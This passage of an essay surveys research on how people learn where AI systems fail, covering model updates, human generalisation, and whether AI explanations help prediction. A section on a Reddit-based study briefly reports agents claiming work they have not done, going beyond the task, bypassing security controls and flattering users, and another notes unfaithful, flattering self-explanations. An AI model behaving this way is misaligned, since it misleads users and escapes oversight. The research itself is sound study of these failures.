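An AI's error boundary may change after a person has learned it. Also in 2019, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues found in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that replacing an AI with a more accurate version can make the team perform worse if the new version fails on cases the old one got right.

A numerical example with Marvin's payoffs shows why. Of 100 objects, 20 are small circles, half of them red, and 10 are large squares. The old AI is wrong about all the small circles and right about everything else. A worker who has learned this overrides the AI on the small circles, accepts the other 80 recommendations and earns $3.20.

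Update A gets all the small circles right but all the large squares wrong, which raises the AI's accuracy from 80% to 90%. The worker still overrides the AI on small circles, so gains nothing from the improvement, and accepts its wrong recommendations on large squares. The 70 correct recommendations the worker accepts earn $2.80 and the ten wrong ones cost $1.60, leaving $1.20.

Update B is also 90% accurate, but its ten errors are all on small red circles, where the old AI failed too. The worker's old habits are now more cautious than necessary but harmless.

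| Version | AI accuracy | Earnings with old habits | Earnings after learning the new boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI | 80% | $3.20 | $3.20 |
| Update A: wrong on large squares | 90% | $1.20 | $3.60 |
| Update B: wrong on small red circles | 90% | $3.20 | $3.60 |

Each new error among the cases the worker trusts costs 20 cents, because the worker loses 16 cents instead of earning 4. Once the worker has learned the new boundary, update A earns 40 cents more per 100 objects than the old AI. But if the worker keeps the old habits for the first 100 objects, it will take another 500 to make up the $2.00 lost. With frequent updates, the worker might never catch up.

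The harm comes from the worker's knowledge of the old AI. Someone who overrode every recommendation would lose nothing from update A, and a worker who had never used the old AI would have no habits to unlearn. The workers most at risk have formed an accurate mental model of the old AI and stopped checking the cases where it used to be reliable.

The researchers measure how well an update preserves people's knowledge with a compatibility score:

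compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

Update A gets 70 of the 80 cases that the old AI got right, so its compatibility is 87.5%. Update B scores 100%. Developers can train a new version with an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right. They may have to give up some accuracy, because the version with the fewest errors overall may not have the fewest new errors.

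A more capable AI can also reduce a team's accuracy if the person counts some evidence twice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) analyses a mathematical model in which a person combines an AI's evidence with their own. If the person weighs the two correctly, the team is at least as accurate as either of them alone. But the AI's evidence may overlap with the person's, as when a doctor and an AI both react to the same shadow on an X-ray. If the doctor treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation, the doctor counts the shadow twice. Under some combinations of overlap and trust, improving the AI then makes the team less accurate. In such cases, the person needs to know what the AI's advice is based on as well as where it tends to fail.

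Besides keeping errors in familiar places, developers can protect people's knowledge by teaching them about the new errors. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggested that every major update should come with a period in which people get to know the new version. They also found, in informal tests, that people's ability to predict one question-answering model carried over to another, so users may not have to start again each time. More recently, *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) found that people forecast a language model's errors better after learning about its failure patterns.

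## How do people judge where a language model will succeed?

Vicki only answered questions about photographs, and Marvin only sorted objects, but someone may ask a language model for a recipe, a legal summary and a spreadsheet formula. Nobody can watch a model attempt fifty examples of every kind of request, so people have to judge how it will do on one question from how it did on others.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" for how people judge where a model will succeed. A person starts with a belief b(x | f), the probability they assign to model f answering question x correctly. After seeing the model's answer to a different question, x′, they revise the belief to b(x | x′, f). For example, someone might give a model a 60% chance of solving a calculus problem, then lower it to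 35% after seeing the model fail at subtraction. Their belief has changed by −0.25.

### How a better model can do worse in use

Developers usually test a model on a fixed set of questions. Its score is Σ p(x) t(x, f(x)), where p(x) is the share of the test that question x makes up, and t is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is not. In ordinary use, people choose the questions. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace p(x) with h(x | f), the share that question x makes up of everything people hand over to this particular model:

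human-deployed performance = Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

People give a model the questions they think it can answer, so the choice of questions depends on the model. For example, a person might give the model question x only if b(x | x′, f), their belief that it will answer correctly, is above 0.9.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two models. Model A gets all arithmetic right and everything else wrong. Model B gets all arithmetic and multivariable calculus right but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn before multivariable calculus. B does at least as well as A on every question.

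Suppose there are 100 questions of each of the three kinds. A's user correctly concludes that it can only do arithmetic, gives it only those 100 questions and gets 100 right answers. B's user sees it solve arithmetic and multivariable problems, assumes it can do all mathematics and gives it all 300 questions. B gets 200 right, so it answers 67% of the questions it is given correctly, compared with 100% for A. The same assumption would be reasonable about a student, since few people master multivariable calculus without single-variable calculus.

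B's user still gets 100 more right answers than A's user, along with 100 wrong ones. B is the worse choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, as is often the case in medicine or law. A user who knew B's error boundary would give it 200 questions, get 200 right answers and be better off than A's user, however harmful mistakes are.

### Which answers change people's minds?

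Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements in an online survey to measure how people generalise. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, covering logic puzzles and subjects such as law, literature and mathematics. Respondents first said how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw how it had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The survey did not name any model.

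Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's beliefs. This was often reasonable, since a right answer about a television sitcom is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. Because random pairs were a slow way to learn about generalisation, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and showed respondents more of those. The dataset therefore contains more changes of belief than a random sample would.

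People generalised similarly enough for software to predict them. BERT reached an AUROC of 0.81 at separating the pairs that changed beliefs from those that did not, while a simpler program given only whether the model had answered x′ correctly reached 0.60. BERT also predicted that a wrong answer would change people's beliefs 46% of the time and a right answer 32% of the time. In one pair, a right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to affect expectations about complex chemistry, but a wrong answer was more likely to do so. One respondent wrote that they had revised their estimate because the model "had a problem with an easy question".

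### Did larger models mislead people more?

Vafa and colleagues then compared these beliefs with the answers of eight models: Alpaca 7B, three sizes of Llama-2, StripedHyena Nous 7B, Mistral Instruct 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They scored each belief b as follows, where y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Confidence earns credit when the model is right, and doubt earns credit when it is wrong. The weight α sets how much the wrong answers matter. A user who hands over any question with at least a 50% chance of success has an α of 1, while one who requires 99% has an α of 99. The researchers divided each model's average score by the highest it could have reached, so that 1 is perfect. These are the results for three of the eight:

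| Model | 50% required | 90% required | 95% required | 99% required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models when right and wrong answers counted equally, but lowest when wrong answers were penalized most heavily. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence in high-stakes uses.

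The evidence for this reversal is weak. When α is 99, the score comes almost entirely from the questions a model gets wrong, and is close to people's average doubt about them. People would have given Alpaca about a 61% chance on the questions it failed, and GPT-4 a percentage point or two more. GPT-4 still had the highest score at the 90% threshold. Dividing by each model's own maximum also removes the benefit of making fewer mistakes, so a cautious user would not necessarily have received more wrong answers from GPT-4. The beliefs in this comparison are also BERT's estimates of what people would think, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. It is safer to conclude that people were poor at anticipating the failures of all eight models, and no better with the most capable one.

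A smaller survey in the same paper used 585 pairs of questions about chemistry and logic to compare how people judge humans and language models. Respondents knew that some answers came from people and others from AI, but not which. The more confident they were in a human's next answer, the more often it was right. With language models, the link between confidence and success was much less clear.

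GPT-4, the strongest of the eight, dates from 2023. Current models fail far fewer questions of this kind, but those failures are not necessarily easier to predict. More recent papers still describe unexpected combinations of abilities. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses "potemkin understanding", a 2025 term for passing one test of a concept but failing another that would be easy for a person who understood it. For example, a model may define metaphor correctly but misjudge which texts contain one. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if people cannot tell where it is reliable.

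### Do people expect AI to struggle where people do?

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge an AI much as they would judge a student, which could explain the mistake B's user makes. On this account, people assume that the AI has a single level of ability within a subject and that what is hard for people is hard for the AI. Under these assumptions, failing an easy question is strong evidence of low ability, and solving a hard one is strong evidence of high ability.

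They tested the idea on 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got 82% right and online participants got 67%. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so how hard people found a problem barely predicted whether ChatGPT would solve it. Participants still expected it to do worse on harder problems, though they expected a drop only about half as steep as for a person. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one. The same idea could explain why most pairs in the other survey didn't change people's beliefs, since people may see ability in mathematics as related to ability in physics but not in literature.

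A second experiment let people learn from feedback over 60 rounds. In each round, participants assigned a problem to a human or an AI and then found out whether their choice had solved it. Colours marked the easy and hard problems. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best plan was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants settled on this plan and 34% gave everything to the AI. When the AI was presented as a "black box", 73% settled on the best plan and 15% gave everything to the AI. Many people can therefore learn an unfamiliar pattern of strengths from regular feedback, but a humanlike presentation seems to make this harder. Participants never saw how the option they rejected would have done, which may partly explain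 why some mistaken beliefs persisted.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) complicates this account. In its experiment, 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it succeeded.

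Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. People bid slightly less after seeing the tool fail on easy diagrams ($0.23) than on hard ones ($0.25), but the difference was not significant. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's ratings of how useful AI would be to them (p = .036), so they may have affected beliefs without much effect on bids. The errors were easy to make sense of because the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a strange pattern of errors if they can see what it is.

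The number of errors people saw also had little effect on their bids. If they had expected the success rate they had just seen, the chance to use the tool would have been worth $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five, but bids fell by only 6 cents instead of 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, however, so some of their caution may have come from doubts about how well they could write them.

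### Expecting an all-round expert

Thinking of ability as a single quantity also affects what people expect across subjects. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on the history of art, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of another person or an AI system. The AI scores came from language models chosen to match the human scores in each topic, so any difference in expectations reflected beliefs about AI.

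A third of participants never learned the real scores. On average, they expected another person to get 0.8 more questions right per set than they did, and an AI to get 3.0 more. Their expectation about AI was wrong for the models in this experiment, partly because the researchers had picked models that were no better than the people. Today's leading models would probably do much better than most people at trivia.

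Kelly and colleagues analysed the estimates with item response theory, a method examiners use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. It places ability and difficulty on the same scale, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. In a common version, someone with ability a answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)). If a is 1, the probability is 73% for a question of difficulty 0 and 27% for one of difficulty 2. Given many people's answers to many questions, a computer can estimate each person's ability and each question's difficulty.

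Kelly and colleagues applied the method to what participants believed. It uses their guesses about a partner's scores to estimate how able they think the partner is and how hard they think each set is for that partner. The researchers compared a version with one overall ability for the partner to a version with a separate ability for each topic. The second version predicted later guesses better, so participants formed some idea of their partner's strengths and weaknesses.

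Participants expected an AI's abilities in different topics to be much more closely related than a person's, but the actual scores were about equally uneven for both. When the less accurate AI systems did worse overall than expected in the first round, participants lowered their estimates by a similar amount in all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their estimates had already been too low. Someone who makes this mistake with a language model may stop using it for tasks it does well after it fails at something else.

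Participants relied less on their own experience when they judged an AI than when they judged other people. Those who thought they had done badly on a set also expected other people to do worse on it, but their expectations of the AI hardly changed. This fits the mathematics experiment, where people linked human difficulty less strongly to an AI's success than to another person's.

Feedback only partly corrected the estimates. Participants who saw the real scores adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, their estimates for the more accurate AI systems were still about 0.6 questions per set higher than for equally accurate people, and their estimates for individual topics were still too close to the overall average.

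### Can ordinary use correct these beliefs?

In these experiments, as in Vicki's training sessions, people could learn because someone told them which answers were right. In ordinary use, a chatbot's answers aren't marked right or wrong, so people have to notice a failure before they can learn from it.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, searched 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024 for signs that users had noticed the model's failures. The users got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations. Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model, labelled the conversations and flagged 62,557 as having gone wrong in some way. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In 12%, the failure was visible, for example because the user complained or corrected the model, and the other 9% were mixed.

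Many users left after an unsatisfactory answer. In other conversations, the model gave a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user meant, or the user accepted a confident answer that was wrong. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where people can often run the code and see it fail.

Users may have noticed some of the 79% of failures that drew no overt sign from them. A person who sees a bad answer may leave without replying, and 63% of all the conversations contained only one user message, which gave the user no later chance to object. Among longer conversations, the share of failures with no overt sign fell to 50%. Some of the failure labels may also be wrong. Two AI annotators gave the same failure label to 94% of a sample, but they could make the same mistakes.

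To see whether newer models fail in the same way, Potts and Sudhof had four of them, including GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the original one-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to below 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user read the new answers or could reply to them. The lower failure rate matters more for learning, because people who see fewer failures have fewer chances to find out where the model is weak.

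People can also misjudge where a model is weak because they notice some kinds of error more than others. Suppose a model makes ten errors in 100 coding tasks and ten in 100 questions about history. If a programmer notices eight of the coding errors and one of the history errors, the model will seem to be right 92% of the time on code and 99% on history. The programmer will double-check the code and trust the history answers, although the model is equally reliable at both. More experience would not correct this belief unless the programmer started checking the history answers.

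People now also delegate whole tasks to agents, which may take many steps that the user never sees. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) uses 163,487 Reddit posts to identify 23 ways in which agents depart from what users expect, such as reporting work they have not done, going beyond the task and getting around security controls. The list excludes cases where an agent lacked the ability to do the task. In a survey, 73 experienced users then each read descriptions of five of these failures and rated how serious each one was and how easy it would be to notice.

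Participants tended to think that the most serious failures were also the hardest to notice. The correlation between their rankings of failures by seriousness and by ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Participants expected to miss serious failures such as an agent bypassing security controls. Flattery and excessive agreement, which are easy to see in an agent's replies, were among the failures they had experienced most often.

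These ratings record how noticeable people think failures are, not how often they notice them. Each description told participants what had gone wrong, which an agent's own report may not do. To measure detection, researchers would have to plant failures in an agent's work and count how many its users find. The figures for experience are also limited, because people can only report failures they know about. Only one of 14 participants said that an agent had exposed private information, which could mean that this rarely happens or that users rarely find out.

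Participants who had experienced a failure rated it about half a point more noticeable, on a five-point scale, than those who found it plausible but had never experienced it. Experience may teach people what to look for. Alternatively, people who encountered the failure without noticing it would have said they had never experienced it, which would make the failure look easier to notice than it is.

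Even failures that people have noticed may not come to mind when they next decide what to delegate. Before showing participants any descriptions of failures, Mittal and colleagues asked them to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Of the 73 participants, 36 described a specific failure of the kind under study, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 types. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it. Across all 23 types, how often people recalled a failure was almost unrelated to how many had experienced it.

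## Do an AI's explanations help people predict it?

People can't watch a language model attempt every kind of request, but they can ask it to explain an answer. A good explanation should help them predict its other answers. Researchers call a model simulatable if a person can predict its outputs on new inputs, and they can judge an explanation by how much it improves those predictions.

In forward simulation, a person sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts what the model will do when part of that input changes. For example, after seeing a model class a film review as positive, the person might predict how it will class a different review (forward) or the same review with "funny" changed to "dull" (counterfactual).

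Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed versions of both tests that isolate what an explanation adds. In their forward test, participants studied 16 examples of a model's outputs without explanations, then predicted its outputs for up to 32 new inputs. They went back to the same 16 examples, this time with explanations, and predicted the same new inputs again. The counterfactual test also had two rounds, with explanations only in the second. The measure is the difference between the rounds:

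simulatability gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

The explanations never covered the cases that participants had to predict, because explaining a case can reveal the model's output. The model was wrong on half the inputs, so someone who always gave the correct answer would match the model only 50% of the time. In the counterfactual test, the change to the input altered the model's output half the time, so always repeating the earlier output would also score 50%.

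### Which explanations helped?

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two kinds of classifier. One labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to classify people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

They tested five kinds of explanation. LIME lists the features that pushed the output one way or the other, with a weight for each. Anchor gives a condition, such as the presence of a certain word, that makes the same output very likely. A prototype explanation shows the most similar case the model has learned, and a decision-boundary explanation changes the input step by step until the output flips. The fifth kind, a composite, combines the other four. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points,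 first by type of data and then by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

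Only LIME's change on income records and the prototype's change in counterfactual tests were statistically significant. Among 20 comparisons, about one would pass the usual threshold by chance. The margins of error were roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, the study gives little reason to expect an explanation to help, and it fits the earlier finding that explanations did not significantly improve predictions of Vicki.

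Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The composite explanations were among the highest rated, but they did not clearly improve participants' predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of anywhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. People's ratings of an explanation may therefore reveal little about whether it helps them predict the model.

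### When a language model explains itself

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. They can write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called a chain-of-thought explanation, or justify the answer afterwards, which is called a post-hoc explanation.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer fits its other answers. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, GPT-4 said yes, because a BLT contains bacon and people in Muslim-majority Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said no. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it misled readers about how GPT-4 would answer the second question.

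For each explanation, language models wrote up to ten follow-up questions. People then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one, using common sense to fill gaps, and the researchers dropped the questions with no implied answer. They scored the rest for precision:

precision = follow-ups answered as the explanation implies ÷ follow-ups with an implied answer

If an explanation implies answers to six of ten follow-up questions and the model gives five of those answers, the explanation's precision is 83%. The researchers also measured generality, or how varied those six questions are. "All birds can fly" applies to more questions than "eagles can fly", so it is more general, but it will mislead people if the model says that penguins can't fly.

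On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Chain-of-thought explanations had no clear advantage over post-hoc ones. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility barely correlated with its precision (about 0.02), so training a model to give explanations that people approve of may not make it more predictable.

Precision does not show how much the explanation helped, because a reader might have predicted the same answers without it. To measure the explanation's effect, researchers need to compare predictions made with and without explanations, as Hase and Bansal did.

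### More confident, but hardly more accurate

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, made this comparison with 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models frequently. They produced seven altered versions of each of 50 yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered. Three language models each wrote one version freely, and the other four versions followed set patterns, such as adding background facts or changing "all" to "some".

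In the first phase, participants saw the original question, the answer a "robot" (GPT-4) had given, and an altered question. They rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they could predict the robot's next answer, guessed whether it would be yes or no, and briefly gave their reasons. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

One original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered no, citing the Oscars' shape and weight, their different purpose and the damage the game would probably do to them. The altered question was whether the Oscars could replace the pins if modified to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. This change removes the objections about shape and weight but not the other two, so a participant could use GPT-4's explanation to justify predicting either answer.

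| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| A key word replaced | 76% | 80% |
| A condition changed ("If ...") | 36% | 40% |
| A word such as "all" made weaker or stronger | 82% | 84% |
| Written freely by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written freely by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
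| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Overall accuracy rose by two percentage points, while mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. When a condition changed, participants did worse than a coin toss even with the explanation.

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations "consistently improve" predictions by both people and language models, but they also call the human gains "modest and uneven". The second description fits the human results better. Each phase had 700 predictions, so the gain was about 14 more correct answers, and Hong and Roth report no significance test. If participants changed 100 of their answers, for example, a net gain of 14 would mean 57 changes from wrong to right and 43 from right to wrong. 100 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about one time in five.

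Practice could also explain the gain. Participants answered the same questions twice, always with the explanation the second time, and no group answered twice without one. The published instructions contain no mention of feedback between the phases, so participants probably did not learn GPT-4's answers, but they had a second chance to think, which alone could have added two points. Familiarity may also have raised their confidence, although a rise of more than one point on a five-point scale seems large for repetition alone.

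Hase and Bansal's experiment had no such control group either, but a strong practice effect should have raised scores with all five kinds of explanation, and several scores barely changed or fell. A future study could measure the practice effect by having some participants answer twice without any explanation.

### Why might an explanation fail to help?

A model's explanation may not be faithful, which means it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, found that faithfulness varied so much between models and tasks that people cannot generally trust a model's explanations of its own answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model may give a coherent but misleading reason because it is flattering the user or making things up.

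*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-5.2. In a moral dilemma, the model chose to let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve, though anyone who had believed its explanation would have predicted that it would let the car drive on again.

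Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients whose records differed in one or two details. Five language models, some of them among the 18, predicted these models' answers. Seeing a model's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model they were predicting, but roughly 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

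To compare tests of different difficulty, the researchers divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 80% to 86% is a normalised gain of 30%, because it covers 6 of the 20 points left to gain. The 18 models' explanations produced normalised gains of 11% to 37%. Hong and Roth's participants gained about 5% by the same formula, although they answered different questions about an older model.

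Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, always predicting the model's most likely answer would have given a normalised gain of 78%, compared with 36% with the explanations.

Most of the benefit also came from having a sensible argument for the answer, rather than from the model's knowledge of itself. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell only slightly, for example from 36% to 32% for the GPT-5 family.

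Developers can train models to give more faithful explanations, but so far this has worked best for narrow problems. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for reasoning that helped another model predict them. The training improved detection by about 35 points when the task was to tell whether a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, had swayed an answer, but it improved predictions on more general follow-up questions by only about 2 points.

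Even a faithful explanation may cover only the case shown. In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, the Anchor method's explanation for a positive judgement of a film review was the single word "bittersweet". The altered review used "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and participants had no basis for a prediction. One of Hong and Roth's participants had the same trouble with a question about buying a Boeing 737-800, because the explanation described what would happen "if all conditions align" and the new question changed the conditions.

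Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found a similar contrast between two kinds of free-text answer. When GPT-4 Turbo explained how it summarised news, for instance by including the key event, 81% to 89% of the details that readers would expect appeared in its next summary, compared with only 51% to 59% when it explained medical suggestions. The medical explanations depended on one patient's symptoms, and only 52 of 90 follow-up cases contained everything the explanation mentioned, compared with 74 of 76 for news.

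Explanations might also encourage people to repeat the earlier answer, though the evidence for this is weak. An explanation gives reasons for that answer, and the one about the Oscars even ends by restating "no". Repeating the earlier answer would have been right for only about 54% of Hong and Roth's full set of altered questions. However, language models that took the same test usually repeated it *less* often after reading an explanation, and Hong and Roth do not report the corresponding figures for people. Their participants' comments suggest that a persuasive detail can instead distract people from what decides the answer. Some participants guessed correctly at first, then changed to a wrong answer because of something in the explanation.

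### Can a language model stand in for people?

Testing people is slow and expensive, so many researchers now use language models as the predictors instead. Chen and colleagues found some support for this substitution. On the general-knowledge questions, GPT-4 agreed with people about as much as people agreed with one another (0.49 versus 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the task was to decide what an explanation implied, which is closer to reading comprehension than to predicting a model.

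The models agreed with people much less when Hong and Roth asked for predictions. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched people's yes-or-no predictions 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them, while coin tosses would match 50% of the time. GPT-4.1, the stronger of the two judges, matched people only about 57% of the time in both phases. A more capable model may therefore be a worse substitute for a person if it notices things that people miss or makes different mistakes.

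The language models also seemed to benefit far more from explanations than people did, with average gains of about 15 points for GPT-4.1 and 30 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to choose. In one condition, GPT-4.1's overall accuracy rose from 66% to 81% with explanations, mainly because it attempted 92% of the questions instead of 77%. On the questions it attempted, its accuracy rose only from 86% to 88%, a gain much closer to that of people.

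Researchers have also tested whether language models can predict agents like those in the strategy games. In *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) showed GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models an agent's recent moves and asked for its next one. The models beat chance when the agent had the simple task of driving a car up a hill, but did worse on harder tasks such as controlling a robot arm. Showing them more of the agent's past moves improved their predictions only up to a point.

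Lu and colleagues did not compare these predictions with people's, but a smaller check suggests why the two might differ. The models judged whether a proposed move was the right next one, and a human reviewer and a program each marked 50 of each model's judgements. The program, which compared the judgements with what the agent did, scored GPT-3.5 at 67% and the larger Llama model at 65%. The reviewer ranked them the other way round, at 60% and 67%, partly because the reviewer counted the agent's illogical moves as wrong. People who predicted a "good" move for Sky, the noughts-and-crosses agent, had likewise judged what made sense instead of what the agent would do.

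A language model can also score well without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers that were wrong on half the test cases. Given only the task description and the category names, the language models scored above 70% on several datasets, and adding explanations changed few of their predictions. The language models seem mostly to have classified the texts themselves, making some of the same mistakes as the classifier.

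Researchers can try to prevent this by replacing category names with labels such as "Class 0", but Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. They wrote explanations that revealed only what a label meant, such as that "Class 0" meant "surgeon". These explanations beat every real method tested, although they contained no information about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend using such explanations as a baseline and testing with more of the cases that the classifier gets wrong.

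Explanations can also help a predictor solve the task the AI was given. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used GPT-5 mini to predict how three smaller models would answer questions about a passage. A chain-of-thought explanation from Llama 3 raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 24 percentage points for Llama 3 and by an average of 18 points for the other two models. Most of the gain therefore came from information about the passage, not about Llama 3.

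One way round this is to ask questions that have no right answer, such as moral dilemmas. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) did this in *ALMANACS*, with GPT-4 as the predictor. Averaged across topics, none of the explanation methods they tested led to better predictions than giving no explanation. GPT-4's results broadly matched those of human evaluators but differed in some cases, so Mills and colleagues recommend using their test alongside human studies.

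## Do people know how well they understand the agent?

People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the illusion, describes their method. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Participants rated their understanding lower after explaining the items than before. They overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities,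 for film plots or for procedures such as cooking pasta.

One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks, "How does this work?" and wants instructions rather than an explanation of short-range radio waves. People can predict an agent without knowing how it works inside, so overestimating their knowledge of its mechanisms does not by itself prove that they overestimate their ability to predict it.

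*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) reports three studies in which explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. After trying to explain a zipper, for example, people said they knew less about how snow forms. Psychologists had long assumed that ratings fall because explaining reveals gaps in what people know about the thing they are explaining. But explaining may make people more modest in general, so a lower rating afterwards does not prove that they have found a specific mistake in their mental model.

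### Testing the illusion with a loan-scoring AI

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to explanations of an AI's decisions. Participants played the part of private lenders. An AI estimated the risk that each loan applicant would miss a payment, and a table showed how much each of seven facts about the applicant had raised or lowered the estimate. These amounts are Shapley values, which divide the difference between the AI's estimate and the average among the facts it used:

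estimated risk = average risk + sum of the contributions

The average risk was 32%. For one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered the estimate by 7 percentage points. Adding the contributions of all the facts to the average gives exactly the estimate for each applicant, but the same fact can contribute a different amount for someone else because the facts interact. A person who learns from this case that "three dependents means 7 points less" may therefore be wrong about the next applicant.

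Forty people did the study on a video call with a moderator, and 107 did it online by themselves. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages. A 1 meant they could name the facts the AI used, a 4 meant they knew which facts mattered more, and a 7 meant they also knew how much each value mattered and how the facts interacted.

| When people rated their understanding | With a moderator | Online |
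|---|---|---|
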